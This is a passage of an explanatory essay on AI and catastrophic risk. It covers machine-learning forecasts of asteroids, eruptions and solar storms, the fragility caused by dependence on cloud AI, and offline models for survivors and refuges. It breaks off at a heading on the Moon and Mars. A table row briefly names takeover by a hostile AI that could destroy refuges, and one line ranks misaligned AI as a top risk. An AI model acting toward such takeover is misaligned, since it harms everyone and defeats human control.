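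The estimated chance of a Moon impact also rose before further observations ruled it out. By May 2025 the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes, and it will remain so until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope could still see it. Webb's observations that month raised the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon from 3.8 to 4.3 percent, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025). In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report Webb observations from February 2026 that cut the uncertainty 32-fold. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, and it cannot hit Earth in the next 100 years. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) calculated almost the same distance, about 22,000 kilometres, from what seem to be images of the asteroid in a 2016 archive.

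De Wit and colleagues expect follow-up observations to become the bottleneck as surveys discover more small asteroids that soon fade from view. Software can search archives and rank targets, but some asteroids will still need time on a space telescope.

### Deflection and its misuse

If an asteroid is on course to hit Earth, an early warning makes it much easier to push aside:

*distance moved ≈ change in speed × time*

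A push of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid about 3,200 kilometres, or half of Earth's radius, in ten years. The real shift can be about three times larger because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. With only one year's warning, the same shift would need a push ten times as large.

In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera arrived in November 2026 and photographed a crater as wide as Dimorphos. DART showed that deflection can work, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that no deflection mission is ready to launch.

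Some scientists have doubted that anyone should build a system for deflecting asteroids. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) argued that the technology would be more dangerous than the asteroids, since whoever can push one away from Earth can also push one towards it. According to Nautilus, Carl Sagan put the chance of needing to deflect an asteroid at about 1 in 10,000 in any 50 years, and thought misuse was almost certainly more likely. The search for large asteroids has strengthened that argument. It has found 95 percent of them, and none is on a collision course, so the chance of needing to deflect a kilometre-sized asteroid in the next 50 years has fallen to about 1 in 200,000, with comets adding a little to that.

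Ord makes a similar point in *The Precipice*. He thinks people are extremely unlikely to cause an impact, deliberately or by accident, but that this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* expresses less concern, and traces the idea to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s. An asteroid would be an awkward weapon because the attacker would have to find one that already passes close to Earth and steer it precisely for years while other countries watched and perhaps pushed it back. Any state able to do that could build nuclear weapons, which are faster and easier to aim.

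AI could remove some of these obstacles by finding more candidate asteroids and helping to plan the manoeuvres. Astronomers can limit the danger by finishing the search before anyone builds a deflection mission. If they find a large asteroid on a collision course, they will probably have decades to build one, so there is little reason to keep one ready for asteroids of that size. The argument is weaker for smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, such as 2024 YR4, because the warning may be only a few years.

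### Hearing more earthquakes under a volcano

A super-eruption would do most of its damage far from the volcano. Sulphur gas would form a haze of fine particles that would dim sunlight for several years, and harvests could fail on every continent. Before ordinary eruptions, rising magma and gas often cause small earthquakes, make the ground swell and change the gases that escape, so observatories monitor all three.

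Machine learning lets scientists detect many more earthquakes. In 2025 researchers used a neural network like those used to monitor nuclear tests to study Campi Flegrei, a volcanic depression near Naples that formed in huge eruptions about 39,000 and 15,000 years ago. More than 360,000 people live inside it, according to Live Science's *AI reveals hidden 'ring fault' that is unleashing earthquakes*. For the period from January 2022 to March 2025, the network increased the number of known earthquakes there from about 12,000 to more than 54,000.

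The extra earthquakes traced a thin, ring-shaped fault around the area where the ground is rising. Nearly all were less than 4 kilometres deep, and Italy's monitoring institute, INGV, found no seismic evidence that much magma was moving. One of the researchers told Stanford University (2025) that the main short-term worry was a moderate, shallow earthquake rather than an eruption. The network therefore helped scientists identify the more urgent danger but did not forecast anything.

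Machine learning can also track a crisis as it happens. The Seismological Society of America's *Machine Learning Detected More Than 60,000 Earthquakes During 2025 Santorini Sequence* (2026) describes how researchers tracked bursts of earthquakes moving along faults near the Greek island at up to 2 kilometres an hour.

### Forecasts that carry over between volcanoes

Most volcanoes have erupted only once or twice in the scientific record, too few times to train a forecasting model. New Zealand's Whakaari is an exception. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model, built from Whakaari's seismic data, that would have warned of four out of five eruptions left out of its training data. The model would have given at least four hours' warning of the 2019 eruption, which killed 22 people.

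In *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn from other volcanoes instead. They combined records of 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes, divided them into 48-hour windows and calculated more than 700 features of each window, such as how strongly and how regularly the ground shook. The model learned which features were unusual in the two days before an eruption. They then tested it on a volcano whose data they had left out.

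The model's accuracy is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen time window before an eruption higher than a randomly chosen quiet one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The model scored about 0.8, while simple measures of shaking scored between 0.5 and 0.74. The model did about as well as models trained on the target volcano.

This measure covers every possible alarm threshold, so it does not give a single hit rate or false-alarm rate. For illustration, a model that scores 0.8 might detect 70 percent of the windows before eruptions and raise false alarms in 25 percent of quiet ones. The training data had about 164 windows before eruptions and 50,000 quiet ones. At those rates, the model would raise about 115 correct alarms and 12,500 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

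Even such a weak warning can be useful if the response is cheap. If closing an island to tourists for two days costs $100,000 and an eruption with tourists present would cost $20 million, closing it is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption in those two days exceeds 0.5 percent. Evacuating Campi Flegrei would cost far more, so officials there would need a much more reliable warning. *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin, 2026) calculates that imperfect forecasts could prevent 30 to 90 percent of avoidable losses, mainly if observatories set their thresholds low enough to miss few eruptions.

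The model gave no warning of the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle in Chile, and its scores for Ontake in Japan stayed high for long periods without an eruption. Adding more than about a dozen volcanoes to the training data hardly improved the model.

### No recording of a super-eruption

The last super-eruption happened in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago, so nobody has recorded one with instruments. A network trained on modern eruptions has no example of the event that matters most for civilisation. Ardid and colleagues' model also estimates only whether a volcano will erupt, not how large the eruption will be.

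A super-eruption might begin with the same signals as a small one, so the model could warn of an eruption without indicating its size. Or the warning signs might build up over decades, and a model that looks at 48 hours of data at a time would miss them. Geologists can study crystals from ancient eruptions to estimate how quickly magma gathered, and simulate the process on computers. Those simulations could supply training data, but a network would learn their errors, and nobody could check how often it detected real super-eruptions. False alarms are easier to foresee, since the ground at Campi Flegrei has risen and fallen for decades without a major eruption.

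A few days' warning would let people near the volcano escape. It would do little for the billions who depend on the next harvests, because no one can stop the eruption and food reserves take years to build. Governments can build those reserves without any forecast.

### Flares, mass ejections and the power grid

Solar storms give more regular warning than volcanoes. A flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio and satellite navigation. It reaches Earth in about eight minutes, at the same time as the light that would reveal it. A coronal mass ejection is a huge cloud of magnetised gas that takes about 15 hours to four days to arrive. It can drive electric currents through the ground and into power lines, where they may overheat large transformers or make the grid unstable. In March 1989 a storm cut off power to six million people in Quebec for about nine hours. A storm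 like the one in 1859 could cause much longer blackouts, and the harm would be greater in a society that depended on AI.

How badly an ejection disrupts the grid depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field, which forecasters can't reliably predict from images of the Sun. They usually learn the direction when the ejection passes spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, 15 to 60 minutes before it arrives.

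The best-known AI model of the Sun is Surya, from NASA and IBM. Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Surya*, trained it on images from a NASA satellite to predict what the Sun would look like an hour later, then adapted it to several forecasting tasks. One was to predict whether a strong flare would occur within 24 hours. The researchers measured this with a skill score:

*skill = hit rate − false-alarm rate*

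Surya scored 0.436, compared with 0.358 and 0.018 for two older neural networks. A model could score 0.436 by, for example, predicting 60 percent of flares and raising false alarms in about 16 percent of the periods without one.

Surya also predicted the speed of the solar wind, the steady stream of particles from the Sun, four days ahead. Its typical error was 76 kilometres per second, compared with 89 for a forecast that assumes the wind repeats every 27 days, as the same side of the Sun turns back towards Earth. Two other models from 2025 had smaller errors, between 61 and 71, but they also used recent measurements of the wind. The comparison is rough because researchers tested the models on different periods.

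Roy and colleagues describe their flare models as a proof of concept, not as ready for daily forecasting. The satellite has observed the Sun only since 2010, and no storm like the one in 1859 has hit Earth in that time. Surya's published tests also don't cover when an ejection will arrive or how its magnetic field will point, the two things grid operators most need to know.

With a few days' notice, grid operators can start extra power stations and postpone maintenance so that every line is available. In the last half hour they can reduce the load on vulnerable transformers. They could even switch off part of the grid, since a planned blackout of a few hours is better than losing transformers that take a year or more to replace. But few operators would do that if the forecasts were often wrong. An AI model that predicted the magnetic field a day ahead would help them far more than a better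 flare forecast.

### How much risk can better warnings remove?

Better warnings could save many lives. About 29 million people live within 10 kilometres of an active volcano, and an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 could kill hundreds of thousands if it hit a city that nobody had evacuated.

The effect on existential risk is much smaller. If better warnings halved every natural risk, they would reduce Ord's total of 1 in 6 by only 1 in 20,000, or about 0.03 percent of that total. Humanity's long survival suggests that Ord's figure for natural risk is not a large underestimate. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse*, which compares AI with solar storms, super-eruptions and pandemics, finds that misaligned AI is probably the greatest risk of the four.

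Halving the natural risks is an optimistic assumption. Ord estimates that supervolcanoes are about a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids and comets, so almost all of the possible gain would have to come from reducing the risk from supervolcanoes. Of these hazards, supervolcanic eruptions are the hardest for machine learning to forecast, and people cannot prevent them.

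## Does dependence on AI make other catastrophes worse?

Once people can no longer do essential work without AI, any disaster that stops the AI stops that work too. Dependence usually builds up gradually. Suppose a hospital starts using AI to schedule operations and order drugs. At first, experienced staff check every decision. After a few years without serious mistakes, the hospital stops replacing staff who leave, lets its paper procedures go out of date and keeps smaller stocks, because the AI predicts demand so well. Each step saves money but makes an outage more harmful:

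*share of work that stops = share done by AI × share of that work that staff can't take over*

If AI does half of a hospital's scheduling and ordering, and staff can take over 80 percent of AI's share, an outage stops 10 percent of the work. If AI does 90 percent and staff can take over only a third of that, an outage stops 60 percent. The danger to society grows when other hospitals, ports and power companies make the same choices and rely on the same few AI models and data centres.

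### One fault that stops many services

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many systems at once because they all depend on the same thing. Suppose five essential services run on separate computers, each of which is down 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are down at a given moment is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. If they all move to one provider that is down 1 percent of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, each service is down only a fifth as much as before, but all five are down together about 32,000 times as often. Each organisation therefore has a good reason to move, and none is held responsible for the extra risk that all five stop at once.

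In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1 percent of those running Windows, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) records that it took about ten days for roughly 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors to come back online.

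### Outages in the cloud

Most people use AI through the cloud, meaning computers in a company's data centres that they reach over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell well over half of the world's cloud computing, so their faults spread widely. On 19 October 2025, a defect in the software that manages internet addresses for an Amazon database made the database unreachable in Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region. Other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed (InfoQ, 2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the thousands of apps and websites that had problems.

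The database recovered in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14, according to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Akamai, which sells competing services, reports that some customers' manual recovery plans failed because they relied on Amazon tools that were also down.

Cloud companies run several sites in each region so that one can take over from another, but this doesn't always protect customers from a local accident. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the power to one of Google's three London sites and disrupted some services for about six hours, affecting banks, courts and hospitals (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

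War can disable several sites at once. In March 2026, Iranian drones knocked out two of Amazon's three sites in the United Arab Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans failed because both sites were lost at once. The outage disrupted services including banking, payments and food delivery.

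ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* had recorded about 22.5 hours of ChatGPT downtime in 12 months, or 0.26 percent of the time. If all three services failed that often, independently and at random times, we would expect them to be down together for about half a second a year. The overlap therefore suggests that the failures were connected, though not necessarily through a shared machine. For example, people who lose one service may overload another.

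A shared data centre might explain part of the overlap. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents a data centre from SpaceX. Claude's errors began about seven minutes before Grok's, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the partners who used it. But Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue", and OpenAI blamed a routing error that began more than an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information has not confirmed a common cause.

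Outages can also cluster by coincidence. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine organisations that had outages between 12 and 17 November, including Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped flights nationwide. The known causes differed. Microsoft had problems after a network upgrade, while the aviation network overloaded, apparently after technicians installed a new router. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research chief of Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, thought the cluster was partly a coincidence and saw a downward trend in outages.

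Bank executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that the outages came from work to fix software flaws, many of which AI had helped to find. Hochstein found explicit reports of such work only at the agency. Even so, a hurried, faulty fix could cause a common-mode failure if thousands of organisations installed it.

### Errors that everyone shares

An AI model can also cause a common-mode failure while it is running normally. Suppose 1,000 food distributors each have a 5 percent chance of ordering too little before a crisis. If they decide independently, about 50 will run short, and the others can help. If they all follow the same model, the average number of shortages is still 50, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 will run short together, with none able to help the others.

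Using different models helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, in one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

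One widely shared error occurred in medicine. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that an independent test gave it an accuracy score of 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. People don't reliably catch such errors. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, wrong AI advice misled even doctors who had trained in using AI.

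### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. A 2025 Polish study followed 19 doctors whose clinics had introduced such a system. When working without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing. The study covered only the three months before and after the introduction and did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

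A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. But given the trial's margin of error, the true rate afterwards could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, so the trial can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. A smaller Polish study (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later performance.

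All these doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves. People would probably lose much more skill if AI did the whole job and the next generation never learned it, but studies lasting months or a few years can't measure that.

### A severe solar storm

Nobody has measured how much AI dependence would worsen a worldwide disaster, so this case and the next rely on reasoning. If a solar storm like the one in 1859 blacked out the eastern United States, water pumps, refrigerators and payment systems would fail with or without AI.

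Data centres could make the blackout itself more likely, because they switch to their own generators when the voltage drops. In July 2024 about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia did this at once after a fault on a power line, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators had to cut generation quickly to match supply to demand. A solar storm could cause similar drops in demand across a much wider area.

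If the grid fails, generators might keep the data centres running for a day or two before they need more fuel. People inside the blackout would often lose access to AI sooner, because many phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. Once the generators stop, customers elsewhere lose access too. This spread to undamaged places is the clearest harm that AI dependence adds. For example, a hospital in Brazil with a working power supply could be unable to schedule operations because of a blackout in Virginia.

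AI dependence could also slow the recovery. Engineers restart a dead grid in small sections and synchronise them before joining them together. If they normally left such decisions to an AI system in the cloud, they might need it to restore power when it couldn't run without that power. Suppose 40 million people would otherwise have waited ten days for electricity, and engineers without enough practice take 20 percent longer. That adds two days for each person, or 80 million person-days without power. Grid operators still train people to do this work, so the delay is a future risk that they can avoid by continuing the training.

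### A war over Taiwan

A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could become nuclear, and it would cut off chips for cars, phones and medical equipment even if no one depended on AI. But AI depends unusually heavily on Taiwan because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, most of them on the island, although it also has factories in Arizona.

If the supply of new chips stopped, AI would keep running at first on existing ones. If 10 percent of chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 73 percent would still work after three years. Growing demand would cause shortages sooner. Armed forces would probably get first claim on the remaining computing power, leaving less for hospitals and freight companies. Freight companies would need help finding new suppliers and shipping routes just then, and those that had dismissed their human planners would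 suffer most.

Attacks on data centres could cause a much faster loss. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, which many civilian organisations also use. An enemy would therefore have a military reason to attack data centres that banks and hospitals need, using missiles, sabotage or AI-assisted hacking. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that after the drone strikes in March, Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical. Recovery would take even longer if Taiwan had stopped supplying replacement chips.

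Most of the harm from a war over Taiwan would still come from the fighting and the loss of ordinary trade. AI dependence might also affect whether the war happens. It could deter China from attacking if Chinese companies needed Taiwan's chips too, or encourage an attack if China expected its rivals to lose more.

### Disasters that leave AI running

A pandemic is different because it doesn't directly damage data centres. If a third of an electricity company's control-room staff were ill, AI could help the others monitor more lines, find faults and decide which repairs to make first. It could also redirect food shipments when a port closed. This would reduce the risk of food and power supplies failing because workers are absent. But without capable robots, AI can't replace the people who repair cables or unload ships.

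Dependence on AI helps on average if AI keeps working in enough disasters. Suppose AI shortens recovery by three days when it works, while lost skills lengthen it by six days when it doesn't. Dependence then shortens the average recovery if AI keeps working in more than two-thirds of disasters. AI probably keeps working in most floods, storms and epidemics, because they leave distant data centres untouched.

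AI's average effect on disasters is a poor guide to existential risk, though, because the disasters most likely to threaten civilisation, such as a large nuclear war, are also the most likely to destroy data centres, power lines and chip supplies together. AI therefore probably makes societies better at handling ordinary disasters but more fragile in the worst ones. The added existential risk seems small today because most essential services can still run without AI, but it will grow if they no longer can.

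### What decides the balance

Being able to run AI offline matters most in a long blackout. A hospital could keep a small AI model on its own computers and power them with a generator. The model would be less capable than the best cloud models, but it would not need the internet or a distant data centre.

Organizations can fall back on manual work only if they have people who still know how to do it. Staff could do each essential task without AI for one day a month, using printed instructions and enough spare stock to allow for slower decisions. Fallback plans must not rely on the same cloud as the system they replace, a flaw some plans had in October 2025.

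Having several suppliers protects customers only if the suppliers fail independently. If two suppliers are each down 1 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a data centre they share, that figure rises to about 0.5 percent. Customers therefore need to know which data centres, power supplies and underlying models each supplier uses.

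Rehearsals show whether the other precautions work, but they carry some risk. In November 2026 the backup site of Workday, a company that runs payroll and timekeeping software, unexpectedly wrote to its live databases during a test. Workday had to restrict access to some systems but resolved the problem the next day (Frank, 2026, *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites*). It would have been far worse to discover the same fault during a long blackout.

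## Can AI help survivors rebuild, or run refuges and space settlements?

An AI model on a local computer could help a hospital through a blackout. It could matter much more if the power grid and data centres never came back and survivors had to restart farming, medicine and manufacturing. GiveWell (2015), which evaluates charities, guessed that civilisation would be significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a global catastrophe, but considered this highly uncertain. People could improve the odds by storing knowledge for survivors, or by keeping a group safe in a refuge on Earth or a settlement in space.

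### What survivors would lack

According to *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015), more than 1 in 10,000 people would probably survive even if the modern world order collapsed. That would be over 800,000 people today. Most houses, farms and mines would remain, except perhaps after a large war. But so few people couldn't keep chip factories, oil rigs and power stations running. They could live on salvaged goods for a while, but would then have to make simpler replacements, often by methods that industry gave up long ago.

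A smaller group would be much worse off. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, argues that 100 people could not support industry and perhaps not even farming. They might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. Their machines would soon break, and most books would have little practical use. A laptop would help them no more than the books. AI would help most if hundreds of thousands of people survived with plenty of things worth repairing.

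| What survivors lack | What a stored AI model can supply |
|---|---|
| Facts and methods | A great deal, such as how to make soap or treat cholera |
| Tools and materials | Advice on finding, repairing or replacing them |
| Energy | Advice, such as how to turn a car's alternator into a wind generator |
| Organisation | Plans, rotas and records, but not trust or authority |
| Skills learned by doing | Explanations and corrections, but not practice |

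Practical skill may be the hardest gap to fill. Few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial finished all their tasks, even with AI. Survivors would have worse equipment but years to practise. Some small models now accept photographs, so a farmer could show one a diseased leaf instead of describing it.

### Running a model on a solar panel

Survivors would need an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a few on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, and compares them to a condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia (Willison (2025)). In 2026 he called Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B excellent and a good size for a reasonably powerful laptop. It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A common way to compress such models stores each parameter in half a byte, which would bring this one to about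 14 gigabytes.

It needs surprisingly little energy. A laptop that draws 50 watts for 8 hours a day uses

*50 watts × 8 hours = 400 watt-hours = 0.4 kilowatt-hours*

A 100-watt solar panel can supply a laptop with 400 watt-hours in 4 hours of full sun, or in 5 hours if charging a battery wastes a fifth of the energy. If a nuclear war or super-eruption blocked 80 percent of the sunlight, the laptop would need five panels instead of one.

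The number of answers this energy can provide depends on how much the model writes for each one. If the laptop writes five words a second, it could give 720 answers of 200 words each in 8 hours. Willison complains that Qwen 3.8 27B does far too much reasoning unless users change its settings. If it wrote 2,000 words of reasoning before each answer, the same energy would produce only about 65 answers, which would still be plenty for a village.

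Survivors would find it much harder to get enough energy for everything else. The same 0.4 kilowatt-hours would boil about four litres of cold water. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes roughly 5,600 kilowatt-hours, or 38 years of output from that one panel. Survivors could therefore learn steelmaking from a stored model long before they had the fuel to do it, and much of the most accessible coal and oil has already been burned.

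### Broken laptops and wrong answers

Nobody could make new laptops for decades, or perhaps centuries. If a town stored 20 and lost 15 percent of them each year, it would have about four left after ten years and probably one or none after twenty. Flash memory also slowly loses data without power. The town should therefore use the early years to train people with the AI and copy its most useful answers onto paper.

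Wrong answers are most dangerous when people can't see that they are wrong. Survivors who follow a bad soap recipe will notice that the soap doesn't set and can try again. But if a model gives too short a boiling time for canned meat, the meat may look and smell normal and still cause botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. After a disaster, the model might be the only source for many miles, with no doctor or website to check its answer against.

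Some survivors would have no access to AI. Most people have never downloaded a model, and a laptop is useless if its owner has died and nobody knows the password. A model that works well in English may work badly in the survivors' language. Whoever controlled the only working computer in a district could also charge for its advice or lie about what it advised.

### Manuals and offline projects

Printed manuals avoid several of these problems. A book needs no power and can last for centuries. An editor and many readers have checked it for mistakes, and every copy contains the same advice. *Offline survival*, a personal web page, recommends some manuals to go with offline AI, including Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch, and David Werner's *Where There Is No Doctor*, a guide to community health care.

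But a book covers only the problems its author foresaw. A model can tailor advice to someone who has the wrong kind of clay or only half the ingredients for a medicine, and it can find the right passage for a reader who doesn't know the technical term. The two work well together, because survivors can use the model to adapt instructions and the books to check doses, temperatures and anything else that could kill them. For anyone who can afford only one, books are probably the better purchase.

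A simple form of offline AI for remote places already exists. SolarSPELL, which supplies solar-powered digital libraries to communities without reliable internet, has worked with students at Arizona State University on a learning assistant based on Meta's open model Llama. They designed it for the Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, and are training it further on locally relevant material. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* recommends packing an open model in an emergency bag alongside water filters and fire starters.

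SolarSPELL is designed for education, and Tulane's article is a recommendation rather than an experiment, so neither shows how much AI would help after a disaster. Researchers could test this by giving some groups an AI model, some groups books and some groups both, cutting them off from the internet for a few weeks, and asking them to purify water, repair a pump and treat simulated patients. The trial would cost little compared with most disaster preparations.

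### Would dangerous technology return sooner?

A model that helps people rebuild medicine and industry could also help them rebuild weapons. Survivors would already know that nuclear bombs and engineered viruses were possible, something earlier scientists took decades to learn. If AI shortened the recovery from 300 years to 100, people might redevelop dangerous technologies before they had re-established stable governments.

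Speed itself would bring only a small gain in safety. On Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, finishing the recovery 200 years earlier would avoid a risk of about 1 in 5,000. What matters more is whether AI changes the chance of recovering at all, and how safe the new civilisation would be:

*chance of a good outcome = chance of recovery × chance of avoiding a later existential catastrophe*

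Suppose the chance of recovery is 90 percent without AI, and the new civilisation would then face the 1-in-6 risk of existential catastrophe that Ord gives for this century. The chance of recovering and then avoiding catastrophe is 75 percent. If AI raised the chance of recovery to 92 percent but also raised the later risk to 1 in 5, the combined chance would fall to just under 74 percent. Apart from Ord's estimate, these numbers are invented, but they show that a small increase in later risk can cancel a useful increase in the chance of recovery.

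The early benefits of AI would probably come long before the dangers. Clean water, crop rotation and basic surgery need little equipment, whereas nuclear weapons and engineered viruses need advanced factories or laboratories. By the time survivors had these, the old laptops running the AI would have stopped working. People who prepare models for recovery can reduce the danger further by leaving out biological design tools, which a village would have no use for.

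### Who could survive in a refuge?

A refuge is a place where people could survive a catastrophe and later help civilisation recover. Beckstead points out that a refuge helps only if the catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not. If the chances of these were 1 in 100, 1 in 2 and 1 in 50, the refuge would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving civilisation. He also reviewed possible catastrophes and found that refuges would be useless in many of them.

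| Catastrophe | Would a refuge help? |
|---|---|
| Takeover by hostile AI | No, because the AI could destroy the refuge too |
| Earthquake or hurricane | No, because civilisation would survive without it |
| Extreme climate change | Hardly, because the damage would last too long |
| Engineered pandemic | Possibly, if the pathogen reached nearly everyone else |
| Nuclear winter, super-eruption or asteroid | Possibly, if people outside fought over too little food |
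| Social collapse | Possibly, if the refuge kept skilled people organised |

Several partial refuges already exist. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, stocked with about four and a half months of food. American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 peoples live without modern technology and have little contact with outsiders, so a pandemic would be unlikely to reach all of them. They might not rebuild an industrial society, though, and some government bunkers would have too few women to rebuild a population.

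A refuge could be small if its only purpose were to prevent extinction. Fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas, according to research Beckstead cites. If 100 survivors doubled their numbers every 70 years, they would reach 8 billion in about 1,800 years. But Beckstead thinks the people in a refuge are very unlikely to be the only survivors, and would rather see money go to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or to ways of producing food quickly in a global shortage.

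One advantage of islands as refuges is that people already live on them. *Islands as refuges for surviving*, by Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, compares islands with bunkers, space colonies and converted nuclear submarines, and describes the submarines as one of the most cost-effective options. Islands are best suited to pandemics, because a government can close the ports and airports, but tsunamis and diseases carried by birds could still reach them. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics, placing Australia first, New Zealand second and Iceland third.

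Unlike a bunker, each of these countries has a working society with farms, hospitals and universities. But they import fuel, medicines and machine parts. A stored model could help their engineers find substitutes, and its mistakes would be less dangerous than in an isolated village because millions of people could check its advice.

Covid-19 partly tested these ideas. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which are very different but were both highly motivated to keep the virus out. Both did so for most of two years, but China then struggled to contain the more contagious Omicron variant, and Western Australia chose to open its borders. People would probably accept strict controls for longer against a virus that killed half its victims. They would also need to impose those controls before the virus arrived.

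### AI and robots in a closed habitat

Bunkers that have to last for years are much harder to run than islands. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) discusses refuges that need nothing from the surface, which protects the occupants but makes food and heat harder to manage. If each person eats 2,100 kilocalories a day (about 2.4 kilowatt-hours), and 2 percent of the electricity used for indoor farming ends up as food, each person's crops would need about 120 kilowatt-hours a day, 300 times as much as the laptop uses.

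For 100 people, that is a constant 500 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat the refuge must remove. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* suggests making food chemically instead of growing it, and carrying heat away through pipe networks near running groundwater or in ice.

AI could help a small crew run a refuge or space settlement. A hundred people can't include a specialist in every disease, pump and crop, so a model that could give some guidance on all of them would be valuable. It could also monitor the air and water for early signs of trouble, predict which parts would fail next and plan the repairs. The crew should still practise running everything by hand in case the software fails.

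Robots could do some of the physical work, including jobs outside in fallout or contaminated air. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That is impressive for a factory, where a person can deal with the failures. But at that rate, a robot doing 100 such jobs a day would need help about four times, and it would have only a 13 percent chance of finishing 50 jobs in a row without a failure.

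Robots would also have more varied work to do in a habitat. That month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. To run a habitat for years without a human crew, robots would need to be able to diagnose a strange noise, take a machine apart, make a missing part and repair one another. Today's robots can reduce a crew's workload but can't yet replace the crew.

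### Plans for the Moon and Mars

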